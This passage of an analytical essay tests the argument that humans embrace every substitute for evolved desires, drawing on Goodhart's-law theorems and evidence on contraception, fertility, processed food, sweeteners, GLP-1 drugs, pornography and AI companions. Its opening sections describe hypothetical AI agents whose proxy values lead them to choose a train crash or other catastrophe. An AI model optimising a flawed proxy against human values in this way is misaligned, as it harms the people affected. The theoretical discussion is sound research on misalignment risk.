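In another of their models, Cross and colleagues test how closely an agent's values match a person's across all possible states of the world, and show that an imperfect match can still lead to catastrophe. An agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. It values three of them exactly as people do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but assigns a value of 1 to the fourth, in which the trains crash. Because it values the crash most, it will always choose it, despite agreeing with people about the other three states. When the possible states form a continuum, a harmful proxy for human values can pass any test that allows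 some mismatch, however strict, because it can differ from those values only in a narrow range around the worst state. Cross and colleagues emphasise that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one, and add that the proxy in their proof isn't a natural one.

Natural selection tested human desires only on options that our ancestors actually encountered. No hunter-gatherer ever came across sucralose, so taste could be a poor guide to nourishment across a wide range of calorie-free sweeteners without selection correcting it.

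*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example even closer to the way selection made people enjoy the means to reproduction. An agent passes through an intermediate state to reach a goal with a large reward $M$, then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state with no reward. The intermediate state is useful only as a step towards the goal, but if a proxy attaches even $M/20$ to it, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there for good. Suppose $M$ is 100 and each trip to the goal is followed by a thousand steps of waiting. Going for the goal then averages about 0.1 a step, while staying put averages 5. A small liking for a means can therefore displace the end if the agent can enjoy the means repeatedly without going further, as contraception lets people do with sex.

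### When optimising a proxy does no harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study when a measure remains useful for pursuing a goal under strong selection. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, $M=G+\xi$, rank the options by $M$, and examine what happens to $G$ among the top few as selection gets stricter. The result depends largely on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. Human height has a light tail, since no adult is twice as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy one, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

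If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both follow normal distributions, which have light tails, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. The correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top options does shrink towards zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend this to goals and discrepancies that are correlated. Let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ that of the discrepancy, with $a>b$, and $c$ their covariance. Then for a high threshold $m$,

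$$E[\,G \mid M>m\,]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

If the goal has twice the variance of the discrepancy and the two are unrelated, the goal rises by two-thirds of a unit for each unit the threshold rises, however high the threshold goes. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because the goal still reaches its maximum even though the measure becomes less informative.

The outcome is worse when the goal has a limited range and the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has a heavy tail. Stricter selection improves the goal at first. After a certain point, an extreme score almost always reflects an extreme discrepancy, and the expected value of the goal falls back to, but not below, the level that random choice would give. If both tails are heavy, the heavier one determines the result. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure is excellent, and its correlation with the goal among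 the top options approaches 1.

Optimising a measure can push the goal's value well below its starting point when the discrepancy between the two depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero for every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail when the goal is worse. Strict enough selection then makes the goal infinitely bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large discrepancies tend to accompany small values of the goal, and optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. The goal reaches that minimum faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, so a light tail alone does not guarantee safety.

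The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak if further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it weak if the goal stays short of its maximum and strong only if the goal sinks to its minimum. If a goal rises and then falls back to its average, the effect is strong by the first definition and weak by the second.

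For many substitutes, the dependent case is probably the relevant one. People buy sucralose because it has no energy and contraception because it prevents conception, so the property that makes these products attractive also makes them fail at the original function. The independent cases describe choosing among fruits much better than choosing among products that a company designed. But this argument rests on examples, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the question of how common heavy tails are in practice to future research.

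El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation relevant to pleasure-oriented media. In it, a recommendation algorithm serves a user who comes to prefer whatever they have already seen, and the measure used to score the algorithm underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, compared with about 56,500 for the version that did best on that goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the option ranked highest by a measure can do badly on the goal even when the two are highly correlated.

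### A law or a conditional statement?

The amount of optimisation matters as well as its target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy encodes an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A second theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, shows that however little information one can convey about the goal, there is a proxy that lets a sufficiently limited agent do better than the status quo. If technology is treated as capability, this gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the gap between desires and their functions widens, because the same desires can serve a function well when people have few options and badly when they have many.

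*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws a stronger practical conclusion about AI, that a principled limit on optimisation is necessary. It argues that some discrepancy between the proxy and the intended goal is inevitable, so a strong Goodhart failure could occur in the development of general-purpose AI. Mathematically, however, an inevitable discrepancy is not enough to produce harm. The normal distributions in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model always contain one, and the goal still improves.

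Those harmless cases show that optimising a proxy does not always end up damaging the goal. According to the theorems, an agent will sacrifice a function if it optimises hard, its desires omit or underweight something the function needs, and its options let it trade that thing for what it wants. New technology often makes the last condition true. Only evidence about people can show whether they optimise their pleasures hard enough and whether their other desires protect the function. For the gap to keep widening, inventors would also have to find substitutes for those protective desires faster than people acquire new ones.

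## Did contraception separate sex from reproduction, and does it explain falling birth rates?

Most people want children for their own sake, and that desire could keep them having children even when contraception is available, much as a desire for fullness kept the agent in the earlier example eating fruit. If births fall anyway, contraception may be the cause, because it prevents unplanned births. Or the cause may be that people have come to want smaller families, and contraception is only the tool they use.

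### How far births have fallen

According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), the world's total fertility rate was 4.8 births per woman in 1970, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at that year's rate for women of that age. Replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the one before, is about 2.1 where mortality is low and nobody migrates. Fertility is below 2.1 in 55% of countries and areas, where more than two-thirds of the world's people live. It is below 1.0 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, and still 4.0 or higher in 13% of countries and areas, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa.

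The United Nations expects the world fertility rate to reach 2.1 in 2050, but births may be falling faster than that. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* covers a 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who used recent birth registrations to calculate a world rate of at most 2.19. They put global replacement at about 2.20, partly because mortality is higher in poor countries, so humanity may just have dropped below it. They acknowledge that the gap could be measurement error. National figures are clearer evidence that very low fertility has spread beyond rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico.

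Fewer births don't necessarily mean fewer descendants. For most of human history the population barely grew, so the average woman must have had only about two children who lived to reproduce, even if she gave birth five or six times. Women worldwide now give birth fewer times on average, but about as many of their children survive. People today have far more food and medicine than their ancestors but don't raise more children, which is odd from the point of view of fitness. South Koreans are having fewer than half the children needed to replace each generation.

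### A decline older than the pill

Birth rates in Europe and Northern America began falling long before the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in the United States in 1960 and became legal in France in 1967. The United Nations dates the start of the decline to the nineteenth century, and historical demographers date France's to the late eighteenth. By the 1930s, women in England, Sweden and several neighbouring countries were having about two children each, or fewer.

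Couples in the early stages of this decline relied largely on withdrawal and abstinence, and some women had abortions. These methods fit poorly with the idea that people pursued sexual pleasure and had fewer births as a side effect. A couple who abstain give up the pleasure to avoid a birth, so they must want a smaller family quite strongly. Later contraceptives made it much easier to limit births, but people had already been doing so for generations.

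Births did not always fall as contraception improved. American fertility rose from a little over two births per woman in the 1930s to more than three and a half in the late 1950s, even though couples still knew how to prevent pregnancy. It then fell below two by the mid-1970s. The pill may well have sped up that fall, but it can't explain the earlier rise.

The United Nations gives two explanations for the general decline, which work together. One is that as countries move from farming to industry, large families bring fewer economic benefits, more children survive infancy, and parents spend more on educating and feeding each one. The other is that new attitudes to family size spread, along with the use of contraception. Demographers call contraception a "proximate determinant" of fertility, meaning that it affects births directly. Income and schooling affect births only through more direct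 factors such as later marriage, contraception or abortion.

### Do women have the number of children they want?

One way to test whether contraception causes lower birth rates, or is only a means of having fewer children, is to ask women how many children they want. *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (Pritchett, 1994) did this with household surveys from developing countries. Its main measure, desired fertility, is each country's fertility rate excluding births beyond the number each woman said she wanted. Across 57 observations, desired fertility accounted for 92% of the variation in actual fertility, and actual fertility was about 0.93 births higher for each additional desired birth.

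Two countries in his data show the pattern. Cameroon had a fertility rate of 6.4 births per woman in 1978 and a desired rate of 6.1. Sri Lanka had a rate of 2.6 in 1987 and a desired rate of 2.2. Unwanted births added 0.3 in Cameroon and 0.4 in Sri Lanka, so they explain none of the 3.8-birth gap between the two countries.

This measure starts from actual births and subtracts some of them, so it is bound to resemble actual fertility to some extent. Mothers may also be unwilling to tell an interviewer that they didn't want a child they already have. Pritchett therefore also estimated desired fertility from a question about the future, using the share of women with two, four or six children who wanted no more. The relationship hardly changed. A simpler measure, the average number of children that women called ideal, accounted for only about 65% of the differences. Pritchett attributes the lower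 figure mainly to measurement error.

Robey, Rutstein and Morris (1993), whom Pritchett quotes, had claimed that contraceptive use explains about 90% of the variation in fertility. Both figures could be right. If women who want fewer children use more contraception, and contraception prevents births, then desires and contraceptive use will both correlate closely with fertility. Pritchett therefore tested how much more of the variation contraceptive use explained after he accounted for desires, and found that it explained little. He concluded that family planning explains at most 5% of the differences between countries. He attributes this to the cost of raising a child, which is so high that the price of contraceptives hardly affects the decision to have one.

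The size of that effect is still in dispute. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with Pritchett that social and economic change is a very important cause of falling fertility, but disagreed that family planning programmes have only a small effect. C-Fam's *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack* reports that Günther and Harttgen later confirmed most of Pritchett's findings, but found that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able than women elsewhere to have the number of children they wanted. C-Fam is a campaigning group with strong views on family planning, so its summary warrants some caution.

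Sex still leads to many unintended pregnancies. Bearak and colleagues (2020), in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimated that there were about 121 million a year between 2015 and 2019, or 48% of all pregnancies, and that 61% of the unintended ones ended in abortion. That is more than 70 million abortions a year, compared with about 132 million births. Contraception has therefore separated sex from reproduction less completely than people usually suggest, and abortion prevents many of the births that people credit contraception with preventing.

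The United Nations finds that people in low-fertility countries also tend to have fewer children than they want. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* reports a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, in which nearly one in five expected to have no children or fewer than they would prefer. Contraception's role in helping people carry out their wishes would not by itself explain why they have fewer children than they want. Housing costs, careers and the lack of a suitable partner could all prevent wanted births.

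### Free contraception and banned abortion

An experiment can show what would happen if contraception became easier to get, which surveys can't. For *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 14,000 households in rural Burkina Faso, where the fertility rate was 4.8 children per woman. They randomly assigned half of 100 health centres to a scheme that gave women vouchers for free contraception for three years. Women near the other centres got a 10% discount. At full price, inserting a contraceptive implant cost about $5, a substantial sum where half the rural population lived on $250 a year or less.

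The free vouchers had no significant effect on births. Across the sample, 62% of women gave birth during the three years. The result rules out, with 95% confidence, a reduction of more than 4.1 percentage points. Women with free vouchers were 20% more likely to redeem them than women with the discount, but the vouchers mostly paid for contraception that women were already using. Some households also received accurate information about falling child mortality or took part in debates about family size, and neither changed the result.

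At the start of the trial, 92% of the women wanted more children, and on average they wanted six, which partly explains the result. But J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that only 35% wanted another child within two years. It also reports that 40% had an unmet need for contraception, meaning they wanted to avoid pregnancy for the time being but used no modern method. Even women who said they couldn't afford contraception had no fewer births when it was free, so price was evidently not what stopped them. Some women worried about side effects, and 30% refused the vouchers.

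Earlier programmes did reduce births. In 1977, health workers in Matlab, in rural Bangladesh, began visiting women at home about every two weeks to offer a choice of contraceptives. They covered roughly half of 141 villages, and the rest kept the usual government service. Dupas and colleagues cite estimates that the programme reduced lifetime fertility by 14% to 23%. They also cite a 15% reduction from a programme in Navrongo, Ghana, and a trial in Malawi in which the proportion of women giving birth over two years fell from 9% to 5%.

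All three programmes combined contraception with education and counselling, so they may have changed how many children women wanted as well as making births easier to avoid. Critics have found design flaws in the Matlab and Navrongo studies, and the Malawi trial enrolled only women who had recently given birth, who may have been postponing their next child. In Ethiopia, a programme that offered contraceptives on credit without counselling had no significant effect on births. The comparison suggests that persuasion and regular contact matter more than price, although the countries differed in many other ways.

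Romania did roughly the reverse in October 1966, when its communist government banned abortion in most cases. Abortion was then the country's main method of birth control, and modern contraceptives were hard to find. The fertility rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year (Pop-Eleches 2006, *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children*). By the early 1980s it was back to about two, although the ban was still in force, because couples had turned to illegal abortions and traditional methods.

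The results from Burkina Faso and Romania are compatible. Women in the Burkina Faso trial could already buy contraceptives, and the vouchers only made them cheaper, whereas Romanians suddenly lost a method that most couples depended on. So the means of avoiding births matter greatly to people who want small families and have no alternative, and much less to people who want six children. Romania's later decline also shows that couples will go to great lengths to limit their families even when the government is trying to stop them.

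### Families before contraception

Critics of Yudkowsky's example object that contraception did not introduce the choice between sex and children, because parents have always been able to limit their families by killing or neglecting newborns. David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood* collects examples from South American foragers. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three per family. In fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers kept families small because a mother who is always moving camp can't easily carry two small children. Farmers, whose children could work, generally had larger families.

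On this view, a desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants. People also needed to want children and to look after them, and selection gave them those desires too. They have always weighed children against other things, and still do. In 2022 Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal reported that about 22% of the Michigan adults they surveyed neither had children nor wanted any, and most of the others were parents or hoped to be. If people still have all these desires, falling birth rates look more like a change in circumstances than a broken link between desire and reproduction.

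This objection defeats the simplest version of the story, in which only sex kept people reproducing until the pill arrived, but it doesn't show that the outcome is the same as before. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that birth rates are falling and that hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. Figures for foragers support the first point. Nancy Howell found an average of 4.7 births among !Kung women in the Kalahari who had finished having children, and Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado estimated about eight for Ache women before they settled on reservations. Anthropologists describe !Kung families as small, but the !Kung average is still roughly twice today's world average.

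Infanticide can also serve reproductive fitness. A mother who abandons a newborn during a shortage may save the three-year-old she is still carrying, and end up with more surviving children than if she had tried to raise both. This explanation is much harder to apply to a well-fed couple in Seoul who stop at one child. The ability to weigh children against other things is ancient, but using it now leaves the couple with fewer children than they could easily raise.

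Defenders of the objection can still argue that very low birth rates are recent and may not last. Whether selection will eventually favour people who want larger families is a separate question.

### Status without extra children

People may have fewer children because wealth and status will give those children an advantage, leaving the family with more descendants in the long run. If so, this form of the objection would fully preserve the link to fitness.

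In *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies*, Pérusse (1993) tested the part of this about men's own offspring. He asked a sample of men in Quebec about their children and their sex lives, and estimated how many conceptions each man's sexual activity would probably have led to without contraception. Higher-status men had more of these potential conceptions but not more children. In some analyses, status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in potential conceptions. Pérusse concluded that status would still bring men more offspring without contraception and monogamy.

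This is probably the best evidence that contraception in particular broke the link between sex and reproduction. Men still pursue status, and status still brings them sex, but it no longer brings them more children. However, potential conceptions are calculated from what men told a researcher about their sex lives, and men may exaggerate. Without contraception, the same men and their partners might also have behaved differently, as French couples did in the eighteenth century.

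Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness*, followed the families of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 over four generations. Those who had fewer children had more successful descendants, by measures such as education and income, and the advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. But people with more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, so the success of small families' descendants did not make up for having fewer children.

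Parents in this study presumably wanted their children to do well, and their children did. In a poor society, children who do well are more likely to survive and marry, so this desire would have increased fitness. In twentieth-century Sweden, nearly all children survived anyway, and spending more on each one mostly bought a better position in society. Satisfying the desire no longer produced extra descendants, which is also decoupling, but contraception was a means of getting what couples wanted rather than a substitute for it. However, the study covers one cohort in one country with a generous welfare state, and spending more on each child could still produce more descendants where poor children often die.

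### Technology that adds births

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, allows reproduction without sex, which is roughly the reverse of what contraception does. Patients put up with injections, surgery and large bills to get it. The procedure itself isn't pleasurable, so its use is good evidence that people want children for their own sake and will adopt technology that helps them have children.

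IVF has had little effect on birth rates so far. American clinics reported 95,860 babies from IVF in 2023, about 2.6% of the country's births. With a fertility rate of roughly 1.6, that amounts to about 0.04 births per woman. Worldwide, IVF has produced somewhat more than ten million children since the first in 1978, about as many as are born in a month. Some couples who used IVF would eventually have conceived without it, and others may have waited too long because they expected it to work, so the net increase in births is probably smaller.

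### How much contraception can account for

World fertility was 4.8 births per woman in 1970 and has since fallen by 2.6. The trials can be used to estimate roughly how much of that fall better access to contraception could explain. If it had reduced births everywhere by the 14% to 23% estimated for Matlab, it would account for 0.7 to 1.1 births, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the fall. At the upper limit from the Burkina Faso trial, a reduction of about 6.5%, it would account for 0.3 births, or an eighth of the fall. The true effect in that trial may have been zero.

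Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the world. The Matlab programme included much more than contraceptives, and the Burkina Faso trial lasted only three years among women who mostly wanted large families. Both also measured the effect of easier access in places that already had some contraception. Judging by the Romanian figures, abolishing all birth control overnight would raise births far more, at least until people adapted. But easier access to contraception seems to explain well under half of the fall in births. Most of the rest probably comes from people wanting smaller families, and from whatever prevents them from having even the children they want.

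## Do people accept every substitute they are offered?

If humanity has taken the bargain "every time", as Yudkowsky and Soares write, contraception should be one case among many. A case fully supports their claim only if most people can get and afford the substitute, most of them use it, and the original function of the desire suffers as a result. Low uptake of a rare or illegal substitute is weak evidence of what people would choose. Even widespread use does little to support the claim if the function survives.

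### Sweet and processed food

A forager could quickly tell whether a plant was worth gathering by tasting it. The anthropologist Stephen Wooding, in Sapiens' *Is a “Sweet Tooth” Genetic?*, points out that people like sugar from birth. The genes for detecting it have survived for hundreds of millions of years in most vertebrates but decayed in many carnivores, which rarely eat it.

Food companies now sell this taste, along with fat and salt, very cheaply. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are industrial products that combine extracts of ordinary foods with additives. They supply more than half of the calories people eat in the United States and Britain, so they clearly meet the conditions on availability and use. It is harder to establish whether they damage the function of eating, because people who eat a lot of them differ in other ways from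 people who don't.

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, avoided this problem by housing 20 adults in a research hospital for four weeks. Each participant had two weeks of ultra-processed meals and two weeks of unprocessed ones, in random order. The two menus offered the same amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and participants could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

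A supernormal stimulus may not explain this, because the participants found the two diets about equally pleasant and ate almost the same amount of sugar on both, a little under 100 grams a day. But they ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals contained about 85% more energy per gram. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compares two ultra-processed diets, one of which took longer to eat, and also finds that eating speed affects energy intake. Protein may have contributed too. Participants ate the same amount of it on both diets, and if people eat until they have had enough protein, they will eat more food overall when protein makes up a smaller share of it. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the difference.

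People therefore overate without enjoying the food more, which doesn't quite match what Yudkowsky and Soares describe. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a later analysis of the same data, finds that people do respond to the calories in energy-rich meals. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* also reanalyses the data, and attributes the lower intake on unprocessed food to a human "nutritional intelligence".

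A longer trial had milder results. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) supplied food to 55 overweight adults in England for two eight-week periods, one on an ultra-processed diet and one on a minimally processed diet. Both diets followed official British advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 1.05% of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2.06% on the minimally processed one. Before the trial they had been getting two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so switching to healthier ultra-processed products may have been enough to make them lose weight.

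The same trial provides some evidence about preferences. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, emphasises that nobody dropped out during the ultra-processed periods, whereas 18% of participants dropped out during the minimally processed ones, even though the food was free and delivered to their homes. Participants also rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour, delivery and preparation.

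Louie argues that none of the four trials on the subject shows that processing itself caused any of the effects, because the diets always differed in other ways. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* disagrees and argues that the trials consistently show harm. It also says that LDL cholesterol improved more on the minimally processed diet in the English trial, but Dicken and colleagues found the reverse. Louie's objection is important for food policy, but it matters less for the claim about substitutes, which concerns the food people buy, whichever of its properties is harmful.

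There is much less evidence that this food reduces fitness. One of the four trials, in Copenhagen, measured sperm quality, which is close to a measure of reproduction. In that trial, 43 young men ate each diet for three weeks. Their sperm quality tended to be worse on the ultra-processed diet, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three weeks is shorter than sperm take to develop. The ultra-processed diet also contained about twenty times as much added sugar as the other diet and a quarter of the fibre.

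Americans have not kept consuming more sugar. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service estimates that the supply of caloric sweeteners fell from 153.6 pounds per person in 1999 to 123.5 pounds in 2023. These figures measure the amount supplied to the market, not the amount people consume. Corn sweeteners account for the entire fall, which the agency attributes to rising corn prices and competition from other sweeteners as well as changing preferences. *The changing American diet, 1999-2012* (Watson, 2014) reports that ice cream consumption also dropped substantially. Yet national health surveys show that adult obesity rose from about 31% to about 40% between 1999 and the early 2020s, so sugar alone can't explain the rise.

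### Sweeteners without calories

Sucralose and similar sweeteners are cheap and widely available, but many people don't consume them. Allison Sylvetsky and colleagues (2017) found that 41% of adults and 25% of children in American dietary surveys from 2009 to 2012 had consumed them.

People who do use sweeteners seem to take in slightly less energy. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews several European trials. In one, 341 overweight adults lost weight for two months and then spent ten months either using sweeteners or avoiding them. The users ended up 1.6 kg lighter on average than the avoiders, and had cut their sugar intake by about twice as much. In another, people on a weight-loss programme lost 7.5 kg in a year if they had drinks with sweeteners and 6.1 kg if they had water. One of the reviewers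 works for Cargill, which makes sweeteners.

The World Health Organization's *Use of non-sugar sweeteners* (2023) reaches a less favourable conclusion. Sweeteners reduced energy intake and weight in trials, most of which lasted three months or less. But the effect on weight was weaker in the few trials that asked regular sugar consumers to switch, and the WHO found no evidence of a long-term benefit. In studies that followed people for years, those who consumed more sweeteners were more likely to become obese, though people already gaining weight may turn to sweeteners for that reason.

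By either account, sweeteners remove some calories but not many. Most people who use them already get plenty of energy, so sucralose is a poor example of a substitute that harms the function a desire was selected for.

Sweeteners don't seem to change the desire itself either. In a third trial that Čad and colleagues review, 180 adults ate diets containing few, some or many sweet foods for six months. Their liking for sweetness stayed the same. Afterwards, those who had eaten few or many sweet foods went back to roughly their normal amount.

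### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

Yudkowsky also uses ice cream to argue that nobody can tell from an agent's training what it will end up wanting. Aliens who knew that human taste buds evolved to detect fat, sugar and salt might guess that people would love raw bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but he thinks they would not guess ice cream.

In November 2025 a blogger tested the aliens' guess by serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt to about ten people at a writers' residency. Among the six who filled in a survey, bear fat and ice cream both averaged 8.5 out of 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one scored them equally. The tasters were volunteers who liked the idea of eating bear fat, and they were comparing it with their memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky replied that if the snack were that good, someone would be selling it, but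 others pointed out that bears are very hard to farm.

One reader argued that well-informed aliens could have predicted ice cream. Farmers can keep cows much more easily than bears, and they can get sugar in bulk more easily from plants than from bees. Cream is also easier to digest than pure fat, because its fat is already dispersed in water. But this reader already knew the answer, and to predict it without hindsight, the aliens would need to know a great deal about farming and digestion.

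The tasting suggests that knowing about taste buds helps us predict fairly well what people would enjoy if they were served it, but only poorly what they will buy in large quantities, because that also depends on what is cheap to produce. There may be many foods that people would like as much as ice cream but will never adopt.

### Drugs that weaken a desire

Many people now take a drug that weakens a desire, whereas a substitute satisfies one. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and makes people feel full sooner and want food less. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) let 30 people with obesity eat as much as they wanted and found that they ate 24% less on semaglutide than on a placebo, and had fewer cravings. In a larger trial by John Wilding and colleagues (2021), participants on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight in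 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on a placebo. The drug may weaken other desires too. In a trial with 48 heavy drinkers, Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) found that low doses reduced craving for alcohol.

In a November 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 18% of American adults said they had taken a GLP-1 drug and 12% said they were currently taking one. In October 2025, Gallup reported that adult obesity had fallen from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025. Gallup's figures rely on self-reported height and weight and can't show that the drugs caused the fall, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

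Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of American patients without diabetes stopped taking these drugs within a year. The drugs suppress the desire to eat without removing it. Within a year of stopping, participants in Wilding's trial regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

If people always took whatever satisfied their desires more, nobody would buy a drug that reduces the pleasure of eating. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the users want something else they evolved to want, such as health or good looks. That may well be true, but here giving up some pleasure brings people's eating closer to what their bodies need.

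### Pornography, games and AI companions

Anyone with a phone can find free pornography. *Documenting Pornography Use in America* (Mark Regnerus, David Gordon and Joseph Price, 2016) estimates that 46% of men and 16% of women aged 18 to 39 deliberately watch it in a given week. Young Americans also have less sex than they used to. Peter Ueda and colleagues (2020) found that the share of men aged 18 to 24 who had not had sex in the past year rose from 19% in 2000–2002 to 31% in 2016–2018.

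It is hard to tell from correlations whether pornography is replacing sex. In *Till Porn Do Us Part* (2018), for example, Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer found that married Americans who began watching pornography between two surveys were about twice as likely as others to be divorced by the next one (11% against 6%). But an unhappy marriage could lead to both pornography use and divorce.

The spread of broadband provides a better test, because some places got easy access to pornography before others for reasons largely unrelated to people's relationships. Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst (2017) estimate that broadband explains at least 7% of the fall in American teenage births between 1999 and 2007. In Germany, Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2019) found that broadband increased births among highly educated women, probably because it let them work from home. Broadband brings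 much else besides pornography, so neither study isolates pornography's effect. But if pornography were driving many people away from sex and parenthood, one would expect a clearer fall in births.

Computer games may have had more effect. Scott South and Lei Lei (2021) found that the share of American men aged 18 to 23 who had had casual sex in the past month fell from 38% in 2007 to 24% in 2017. More gaming accounted statistically for part of the fall, but so did less drinking and the growing number of young men living with their parents. The analysis can't show whether gaming keeps men at home or whether men who are at home anyway play more.

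Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues (2024) could make a cleaner comparison because shops in Japan used lotteries to allocate scarce game consoles during the pandemic. Winners reported slightly better mental well-being than losers. This is good evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns well-being, not how many friends people had.

AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, are the newest of these substitutes and potentially the closest imitation. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, 72% of American teenagers had tried one and about half used one regularly. But 80% of the users said they spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

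Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, not how long people talked, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned whether people talked to a chatbot, and found that a conversation with one relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a stranger. That relief could also weaken the motive to meet people, but nobody has yet followed users long enough to find out.

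### Stimulating the brain directly

James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would press a lever to send a small electric current into parts of their brains. One rat did so more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) gave rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for the current. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the current and starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had found their strongest effects, kept eating.

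A few people have had similar electrodes. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a patient known as B-19 stimulate his own brain. The experiment is now notorious because Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation. B-19 pressed the button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach suspect that such electrodes mostly made people want more stimulation without giving them much enjoyment.

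Two patients are too few to show what most people would do. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes in well over 100,000 people, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease. Compulsive use has been rare, but these electrodes target circuits that control movement. Nobody sells electrodes for pleasure, so the best evidence comes from drugs.

James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler (1994) used a national survey to estimate what share of Americans who had tried a drug had ever become dependent on it. The figures were 32% for tobacco, 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine, 15% for alcohol and 9% for cannabis. Later surveys found higher figures for some of these, especially tobacco, but for most drugs, most people who try them never become dependent. Dependence can also end when circumstances change. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about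 12% relapsed within three years of coming home.

Only about 2% of Americans have ever tried heroin, but it is illegal and dangerous, so this is weak evidence of what people would do if a safe version were on sale. Alcohol and tobacco are better tests. Gallup found in 2025 that 54% of American adults drank, the lowest figure since it began asking in 1939. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023, after doctors established that smoking kills and governments taxed and restricted it. Many people can therefore give up an addictive pleasure, although it took half a century and a great deal of pressure.

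### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a substitute for any real experience. A machine could give you whatever experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel.

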